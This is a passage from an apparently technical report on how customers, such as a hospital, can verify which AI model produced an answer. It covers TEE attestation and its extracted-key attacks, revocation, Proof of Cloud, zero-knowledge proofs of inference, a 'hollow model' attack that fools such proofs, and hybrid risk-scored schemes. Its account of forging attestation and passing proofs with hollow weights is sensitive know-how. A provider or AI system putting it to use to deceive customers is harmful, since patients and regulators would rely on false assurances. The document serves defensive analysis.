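When a maker fixes a firmware flaw, attestation reports from updated machines show the new version, and a verifier that requires that version will reject machines without the fix. The maker can also certify new keys for the updated machines, so keys stolen earlier are no longer useful. Intel calls this TCB recovery (TCB stands for trusted computing base, the components that security depends on).

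Updates can help even with flaws outside the threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that AMD considers out of scope because exploiting it requires physical access. AMD still released fixes for several generations of server processors in December 2025. It lists a platform information bit next to each fix, presumably so that verifiers can tell whether a machine has it.

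Battering RAM exploits a weakness that no update can fix, as its researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek. The Ritual engineer says updates can't fix WireTap or TEE.fail either, and expects the vulnerability to last as long as the hardware. Issuing new keys doesn't solve the problem, because a provider that extracted the old key can extract the new one, and the TEE.fail attack took only about 15 minutes.

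Updates add no new company to trust, but the hospital now relies on the chip maker it already trusts to find, fix and disclose flaws promptly. It also relies on whoever sets the verifier's policy to reject old versions. Cohere treats an out-of-date report as a warning, so a hospital that wanted this protection would have to treat it as a failure. Even a strict policy would have accepted the fully updated machines in TEE.fail.

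### Revocation

The maker can also revoke a stolen key's certificate. Verifiers that check the maker's revocation list will then reject anything the key signs, but not all verifiers check it, as zkSecurity found with dstack.

Someone must also discover the theft, and the dishonest provider, who owns the server, won't report it. An appraiser that sees evidence from many customers might notice that one chip appears to be running in several places at once. The hospital sees only the evidence sent to it, so it would have to trust the appraiser to watch for this and the maker to act on the appraiser's report.

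The maker could instead revoke every chip vulnerable to the attack. But according to the Ritual engineer, TEE.fail affects every TDX-capable processor since the fourth generation of Intel's Xeon Scalable line, so revoking them all would shut down TDX for honest providers too.

### Proof of Cloud

If chips can't resist physical attackers, a customer can ask for evidence that the server is somewhere those attackers can't reach. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach call this Proof of Cloud, which they define as cryptographic proof that a confidential workload is running on hardware within a known provider's infrastructure.

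Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE):

1. When a cloud provider installs a server, the server generates an identity that stays the same until a factory reset.
2. The cloud provider signs a statement that this identity belongs to a server it owns.
3. The server includes the identity in each attestation report, and the customer's verifier looks for a matching statement.

A reseller that extracts a key from a server in its own office would fail this check, because no cloud provider has endorsed that server. But the check doesn't make keys harder to extract from the chip. Someone who stole an endorsed server's key could forge reports that carry the server's endorsed identity and pass.

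An endorsement can also remain valid after it stops being true. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest data-centre operator could remove an endorsed server, which would still produce valid evidence elsewhere. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) gives no direct way to revoke a single endorsement. Intel's software makes endorsements valid for five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues advise shorter periods. They also recommend a factory reset when a server changes hands, which gives the server a new identity and makes all its old endorsements useless, but a dishonest seller could skip the reset.

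With POE, the hospital must also trust the cloud provider to guard its buildings and keep an accurate inventory. Someone other than the server's owner may sign the endorsement, so the hospital may have to trust that signer too. It also needs a reliable source for the signer's certificate, since Bronk and colleagues leave this to each deployment.

Flashbots, a blockchain research company where Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach work, has developed an alternative called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It combines the processor's evidence with evidence from a separate security chip, whose certificates come from the infrastructure's owner. Unlike POE, DCEA also checks the hypervisor, but it takes more work to integrate. The hospital would have to trust the second chip's maker as well as the cloud provider.

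An alliance also called Proof of Cloud uses human witnesses to confirm that a particular provider controls particular hardware. This doesn't require the cloud provider's signature, but the hospital has to trust the witnesses. The Ritual engineer reports that the alliance had not deployed its planned cryptographic checks or continuous monitoring, and doubts that inspecting each processor can scale.

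Microsoft already offers a form of this evidence. The virtual security chip in an Azure confidential machine has a certificate that leads back to Microsoft, so Cohere could use it to show the hospital that its AMD vaults run in Azure. Intel has published open-source tools to create and check endorsements under its own scheme, but the Ritual engineer knew of no equivalent for AMD processors.

### Evidence from more than one maker

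The hospital could require signatures from two chip makers, so that one maker's failure would not be enough to fool it. NVIDIA's service does not provide this safeguard, even though it checks the GPU's report together with evidence from an Intel or AMD processor, because a failure in one part can defeat the whole check. According to SecurityWeek, the TEE.fail researchers explained that attackers could use extracted CPU attestation keys to compromise NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI workloads without any TEE. The hospital could then receive answers from an unprotected machine even if the GPU's own key were safe.

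The hospital would get more independent evidence from two complete services, one on Intel processors and one on AMD's. It could choose services with different operators, send some of its notes to both and compare the answers using shared seeds or a similar method.

Even then, the two makers can fail together. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of being able to forge each maker's evidence in a given year. If the two risks were independent, the chance of being able to forge both would be

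$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$$

But if three of those five percentage points come from a weakness that the makers share, the chance is at least 3 percent. These numbers are invented, but makers do share weaknesses. TEE.fail and DDRop each affected both Intel and AMD, and DDRop did so because both companies' memory encryption lacked the same protection.

With this remedy, the hospital must also trust a second chip maker and a second operator, but how much depends on what it wants to protect. The Ritual engineer notes that one honest operator is enough to expose a difference between the answers, but each additional operator that holds a secret could leak it. The hospital would therefore have better evidence of which model is running but less protection for its patients' records. It could reduce the exposure by sending only invented notes to the second service, but the check would then work only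 if the first provider couldn't tell them from real ones.

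## Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets a hospital check that an answer came from a particular closed model without having a copy of the weights, and an attacker can't forge the proof with a key stolen from a chip. The provider runs the model and produces the proof, which the hospital checks with a program that doesn't need a GPU. Nobody has to sign the result, because anyone with the proof can repeat the check.

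Both sides know the model's architecture $A$ (the number, type and size of its layers), the input $x$, the output $y$ and the weight commitment $c$. The provider proves that it knows weights $W$ for which

$$\mathrm{Commit}(W) = c \quad \text{and} \quad f_A(W, x) = y$$

where $f_A(W, x)$ is the result of running the architecture with those weights on that input. If the provider commits to one set of weights and answers with an 8-bit copy, it can't produce a valid proof for any answer that the committed weights would not have given.

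### From a neural network to equations

The provider and the hospital go through five steps:

1. The provider publishes the commitment $c$, once for each version of the model.
2. It rewrites the model's calculations as equations between whole numbers.
3. It handles the calculations that don't fit such equations with lookup tables.
4. For a given request, it produces a proof that all the equations hold.
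5. The hospital checks the proof against $c$, its own prompt and the response.

The whole numbers in step 2 belong to a finite field, which consists of the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ with arithmetic modulo a prime $p$. In *NanoZK*, $p$ is about $2^{255}$. Because models compute with fractions, the provider multiplies each value by a fixed power of two and drops any remaining fraction. With a multiplier of $2^{15}$, 0.3 becomes 9,830, since $0.3 \times 2^{15}$ is 9,830.4. Addition in a field is exact, so, unlike on a GPU, the order of the additions can't change the total.

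Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, and the hospital can check a product without repeating it. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) uses the sumcheck protocol, which turns both sides of an equation into polynomials. Two different polynomials agree at only a tiny fraction of the points in a large field, so if the provider's product is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ at a random point. Multiplying a 512 × 8,192 matrix by an 8,192 × 8,192 one takes $2^9 \times 2^{13} \times 2^{13} = 2^{35}$ multiplications, or about 34 billion, but the hospital needs only 35 short rounds to check the result. At the end it needs the value of the weight polynomial at one random point. The provider supplies that value with a proof that it agrees with $c$, which ties the calculation to the committed weights.

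Some operations, such as the exponentials inside the model, are not sums and products. For these, both sides agree on a public table of inputs and outputs, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table. *zkLLM* does this with the identity

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\beta + s_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{\beta + t_j}$$

Here each number $s_i$ encodes one pair the provider used, each $t_j$ encodes one table entry, and $m_j$ is the number of times the provider used that entry. The verifier picks $\beta$ at random after the provider has fixed everything else. If the provider used entries encoded as 5, 5 and 9, both sides equal $2/(\beta+5) + 1/(\beta+9)$. If it used a pair that isn't in the table, no choice of $m_j$ makes the two sides equal, except at a few values of $\beta$.

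Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, is harder to handle because each probability depends on every score, so a single table would need an entry for every possible list. In *NanoZK*, the provider subtracts the largest score from all of them, looks up each exponential, adds the exponentials, looks up the reciprocal of the total and multiplies each exponential by it. In *zkLLM*, the provider subtracts a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, then splits each score into digits and looks up each digit separately, which works because $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$. The verifier only has to check that the probabilities add up to 1, not how the provider found the constant. Normalisation, which keeps the values in each layer at a similar scale, needs one more table, for the inverse square root.

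*NanoZK* proves each layer's computation separately. The provider publishes a commitment to the values that pass between layers, so each proof must use the previous layer's output as its input. A hash function replaces the verifier's random choices, so the proof is a file that a regulator can check months later without interacting with the provider.

### Soundness protects the customer, zero-knowledge the owner

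*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists three properties of a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means a dishonest prover can't convince the verifier of a false one. Zero-knowledge means the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

The hospital depends on soundness. *NanoZK* puts the chance that a false proof passes at about $3 \times 10^{-37}$ for a 32-layer model, if the cryptography is unbroken and the equations describe the model correctly. The zero-knowledge property protects the owner of the weights but does not make the answer more reliable. The hospital could do without that property if it used an open-weight model.

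Neither property hides the patients' records from the provider, which needs the prompt to run the model, but zero-knowledge can hide them from other people. *NanoZK* allows the input to be kept secret from the verifier, so an outside auditor could confirm which model wrote a summary without reading the doctor's notes.

If the hospital also wants to hide its prompts from the provider, it needs a different protocol. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes one that lets a customer use Llama 2 70B, a model the size of the hospital's, with 179 MB of local storage instead of 140 GB.

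### Layers, tokens and whole responses

Developers quote proving times for different amounts of work, so the figures need labels.

| System | Model | What the figures cover | Proving | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 13B | One pass over 2,048 input tokens | Under 15 minutes | 1 to 3 seconds |
| NanoZK (2026) | GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters | One layer | 68 seconds on a GPU (projected) | About 30 seconds (projected) |
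| NanoZK (2026) | GPT-2 Small | One pass through all 12 layers | 14 minutes on one GPU, 2 minutes on 12 (projected) | 6 minutes, or 30 seconds with 12 threads (projected) |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | All the tokens of a response | 174 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | All the tokens of a response | 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |

*Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) gives the input length for zkLLM and compares its 15-minute proving time with less than 0.1 seconds per token for ordinary inference. zkLLM ran on NVIDIA A100 GPUs and produced proofs smaller than 200 kB. Each pass through a model generates one new token, so a provider that proved each token of a 400-token summary separately, at 15 minutes each, would need 100 hours.

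*NanoZK*, first released in March 2026, has proofs of about 83 KB for all 12 layers, but its developer measured only parts of the system, on one Intel Xeon processor without a GPU. The largest complete layer it proved had a width of 128, compared with 768 in GPT-2 Small, and took 94 seconds. A layer of width 256 needed more than the machine's 64 GB of memory. The paper's most favorable figures, 6.3 seconds to prove and 22 milliseconds to verify, are for the simpler half of a layer. The attention half, which relates the text's tokens to one another, took 184 seconds to prove and 3.4 seconds to verify at width 256. An appendix lists a verification time of 25 milliseconds for attention at the same width on another computer. The appendix includes a warning against comparing the two sets of figures, and a faster processor could not explain a gap of more than a hundredfold, so the verification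 times need an independent test.

Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at the proof-system company Lagrange Labs, describe DeepProve as the first efficient system to prove every token of a response. They say zkLLM covers only some components of inference, such as softmax, although zkLLM's developers claimed to prove the entire process. DeepProve saves a great deal of work by certifying the finished sequence of tokens instead of retracing how the model generated it. At the speeds in the table, proving a 400-token summary would take a little over two minutes with GPT-2 and nearly five with Gemma 3. Using several machines raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

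Lagrange Labs released the software as open source in June 2026. The company said in its announcement that customers can verify proofs in milliseconds, but Gailly and colleagues report that verification takes seconds, which is the safer figure for planning.

According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a newer and far more ambitious claim comes from the makers of a product called Attestable, who report 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on a single H100 GPU. At that rate, the 400-token summary would take under eight seconds. As of 12 August 2026, they had not said which proof system they use or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the benchmark. noze also cites a 2025 paper in which Llama 3 8B took 150 seconds per token on one processor core, but warns that the hardware and conditions are too different for the comparison to measure progress.

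The hospital's model has five times as many parameters as the largest in the table. If zkLLM's proving time grew in proportion to model size, proving one pass would take about 80 minutes. A doctor can't wait that long for a summary, but the provider could return the summary at once and generate the proof overnight.

### The proved model is a fixed-point copy

The equations describe a version of the model in fixed-point arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers are always the same distance apart. Providers normally serve models in floating point, where numbers get closer together near zero. In a fixed-point format with 15 binary places, the step is about 0.00003, so 0.00001 rounds to zero. The floating-point format bfloat16 can still represent 0.00001 to two or three significant digits.

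The proved model is therefore a mechanical transformation of the published one under Cisco's byte-level definition, as an 8-bit copy is. The effect on quality seems to be small. *NanoZK* reports that its tables change perplexity by less than 0.01 percent, compared with under 0.5 percent for zkLLM. But perplexity is an average, and the fixed-point and floating-point models can still choose different tokens when two are nearly tied.

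An honest provider could therefore serve a summary from its GPUs and be unable to prove the inference behind it. *AZR* (Virani, 2026) requires providers to register one 16-bit fixed-point standard along with each model, because a provider that rounds differently from the agreed equations will have its honest answers rejected. The provider would have to use that standard when serving customers too. Otherwise the proof has to allow small discrepancies, as Song's design does, and a close copy of the model might stay within them.

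If the model is open-weight, the hospital can apply the public rounding rule to the published file and compute $c$ itself. It should also repeat its own tests on the fixed-point version, since the proofs will cover that version.

### Random choices and the seed

Proofs are simplest when the model always picks the most likely token. *NanoZK* covers only this case. The documentation for the *DeepProve* software also describes proofs that cover the computation from the input tokens to the highest-scoring next token.

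If the model picks tokens at random, the proof also has to cover the random numbers. *NanoZK* suggests that the provider reveal them or commit to them verifiably, but implements neither. The hospital should not let the provider choose the seed after seeing the prompt, because the provider could then search for a seed that makes the real model's output match a cheap model's. If the real model outputs "yes" to a question 5 percent of the time, the provider would need about 20 tries to match a cheap model's "yes", and the proof would then be valid. This search is impractical for a 400-token summary because too many tokens would have to match. The hospital can prevent it by setting the seed with each request, as it would for Token-DiFR.

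### What the hospital still has to trust

zkLLM and NanoZK rely on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve. Anyone with such a computer could forge proofs and backdate them, so a regulator would want reliable evidence of when an old proof was made. STARKs, another family of proof systems, are designed to resist quantum computers, but their proofs are larger.

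Some proof systems need public parameters generated from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs that pass verification. To prevent this, developers usually hold a ceremony in which many people each contribute a secret and then destroy it. Forgery is prevented as long as at least one participant does this honestly. Virani's design uses Groth16, whose proofs are only about 200 bytes long but which needs a new ceremony for every set of equations, so a provider with several architectures would need several ceremonies. PLONK can use one ceremony for many sets of equations, while STARKs, zkLLM and NanoZK don't need a ceremony.

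If a programmer leaves out one of the equations that describe the model, a dishonest provider may be able to satisfy all the others with a false result, and every proof will pass. *NanoZK*'s soundness theorem assumes that the equations describe the model faithfully, so someone has to review them, along with the verifier software. The open-source release of DeepProve lets outsiders review both for that system. The equations can also catch a hidden system prompt, which a file scan misses. If they take the hospital's exact prompt as $x$, an answer that the provider obtained with a hidden system prompt will normally fail.

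The hospital also has to check every layer. *NanoZK* offers an audit that takes less computation because it verifies only the layers to which the model is most sensitive, but the provider can then tamper with the others. If the hospital checks only some layers, the provider must not know which ones until it has committed to the values passed between all the layers.

The hospital must trust **whoever says that $c$ is the commitment to the named model**. *NanoZK* calls for a trusted public registry of commitments. The hospital doesn't need one for an open-weight model, but for a closed model it can only rely on the owner's claim, as with Tinfoil's root hashes.

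A regulator can check the proof for the summary that omitted an allergy without trusting the hospital or the provider about the calculation. The regulator still has to find out whether the input was genuine. The hospital could delete the allergy from the doctor's notes, rerun the same model and get a valid proof for the new summary. A signed receipt from the day of the original request would expose this.

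### A valid proof from a hollow model

Even a valid proof against the right commitment doesn't show that all the committed weights contribute to the answer. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a dishonest owner can place a small model inside the architecture of a large one, fill the remaining space with weights that have no effect on the answer, and commit to the whole. The owner then serves customers with the small model alone. When someone asks for a proof, the owner produces one for the large model, which is valid because the large model would have given the same answer.

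The cryptography holds here, but the statement it proves is only that certain weights lead from $x$ to $y$, not how much computation was done to get there. Gong and colleagues found that the glossary of Ledger, a cryptocurrency wallet maker, described such proofs as containing the model's size and confirming that the computation took place.

They tested the attack on the proof system that Qu, Sun and colleagues described in *zkGPT*. The small model had six layers of width 512, and the declared model had 12 layers of width 1,024.

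| | Small model, honestly declared | Hollow model | Genuine large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to process the prompt | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Time to generate a token | 1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Time to prove | 1 | 4.81 | 4.74 |
| Proof size | 45.6 KB | 88.3 KB | 88.3 KB |

The times are multiples of those in the first column. The owner saves on serving but pays the full price for each proof. Since a proof costs far more than an answer, the fraud is profitable only if customers ask for proofs of a small share of the responses, which is also all that most customers could afford.

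The attack doesn't affect a hospital that buys the published 70-billion-parameter model, because $c$ then fixes the published weights. Gong and colleagues exclude such cases from their claim. Even with a closed model, the hospital receives exactly the answers that the committed weights give. If it tested those weights on its own discharge summaries and was satisfied, its test results still hold, though it has overpaid. The conference's reviewers also questioned the owner's motive for exaggerating the model's size. Many customers judge a model by its answers rather than its size, a large exaggeration may show in the quality of those answers, and a small one may save little.

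Gong and colleagues consider three remedies:

- The owner could also prove that its weights have some structure that a hollow model lacks, for example that no matrix consists of zeros. This makes proofs slower, and another hollow design could probably satisfy the same condition.
- Auditors could send difficult prompts, or have parts of the model switched off to see whether the answers get worse. This makes cheating riskier but doesn't rule it out.
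- The owner could run the model in a TEE. If the attested software carries out every declared layer, a hollow model costs as much to run as a genuine one.

The last remedy brings back the chip maker, whom the hospital hoped to avoid by asking for a proof.

### Hardware evidence for every response, proofs for a few

Attestation is fast but depends on keys that attackers have extracted. Proofs don't need those keys but are slow, so several designs combine the two. Most come from blockchain projects, where a program may have to act on a model's answer without any human to question it. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such combination. Virani objects that it applies the same policy to every request, regardless of the stakes.

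In Virani's own design, AZR, each request gets a risk score

$$R = \alpha V + \beta A + \gamma D$$

where $V$ is the money at stake, $A$ is the doubt about the machine and its operator, and $D$ is the sensitivity of the data. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to 1. The score determines which checks the response must pass.

| Risk | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Low | TEE attestation |
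| Medium | Attestation, plus a period in which challengers can dispute the answer |
| High | Attestation and the dispute period, plus a zero-knowledge proof |

Challengers are independent operators who rerun the model. If one gets a different result, a refereed procedure like the one in *Verde* narrows the dispute to a single step, which the blockchain recomputes. The challenge period is seven days on Optimism, an existing system that works this way.

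The scoring works poorly for the hospital. With equal weights, a discharge summary with the highest possible sensitivity, little money at stake ($V = 0.1$) and a fairly trustworthy machine ($A = 0.2$) scores only 0.43, which may be too low to require a proof. Virani acknowledges that adding the risks ignores how they can combine. A higher score would bring in challengers, who can't rerun the model without the doctor's notes. Virani notes that dispute systems normally make inputs public but doesn't explain how AZR's challengers would manage without them.

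Virani reports that AZR cuts blockchain fees by 61 percent compared with proving everything, for a small language model and a workload in which a fifth of the requests are high-risk. Several of the paper's figures are projections from other people's benchmarks, and Virani has not yet built a complete prototype.

### When the assumptions back each other up

If the hospital accepts a response only when every check passes, a cheat has to defeat all of them. Let $p_{\text{hw}}$ be the chance that the attacker can forge the hardware evidence and $p_{\text{nc}}$ the chance that no challenger responds in time. If the two are independent, a false answer at the medium level passes with probability

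$$p_{\text{hw}} \times p_{\text{nc}}$$

Virani considers three challengers, each online 99 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three are absent with probability $0.01^3$, or one in a million. With a 1 percent chance of forged hardware evidence, a false answer would pass once in 100 million attempts. But an attacker with the means to extract a chip's key may also be able to pay the challengers to stay away. The dispute period then adds no protection, and the chance that a false answer passes is again 1 percent, which Virani gives as the cautious figure.

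A valid proof at the high-risk level protects the hospital even if the chip's key has leaked. But the proof arrives minutes or hours after the answer, so a doctor who acts on the summary before then is relying on the attestation alone.

Every level depends on the registry being correct. AZR checks the hashes in both the attestation and the proof against it, so one false entry would defeat both checks. The registry's hash is computed in advance, because hashing the 14 GB of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 15 seconds, too long to repeat for every request. Every level therefore also depends on the TEE checking the weights against that hash when it loads them, as Tinfoil's machines do. Without that check, the attestation is not evidence about the weights.

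Across the whole service, the hospital has to trust both the chip maker and the scoring. Low-risk responses depend entirely on the chip maker, and anyone who understates a request's stakes can move it to a weaker check. Virani requires a deposit that the cheat can lose, but understating the stakes also reduces the deposit. The hospital could avoid relying on the scoring by demanding attestation for every summary and choosing at random, after the answers arrive, which ones the provider must prove. A provider with a stolen key would then risk exposure on every summary it substituted, including ones it considered unimportant.

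Each additional party that can read the patients' records, such as a second TEE operator or a challenger who reruns the model, could leak them. Proofs that hide the input from the verifier add no such party.
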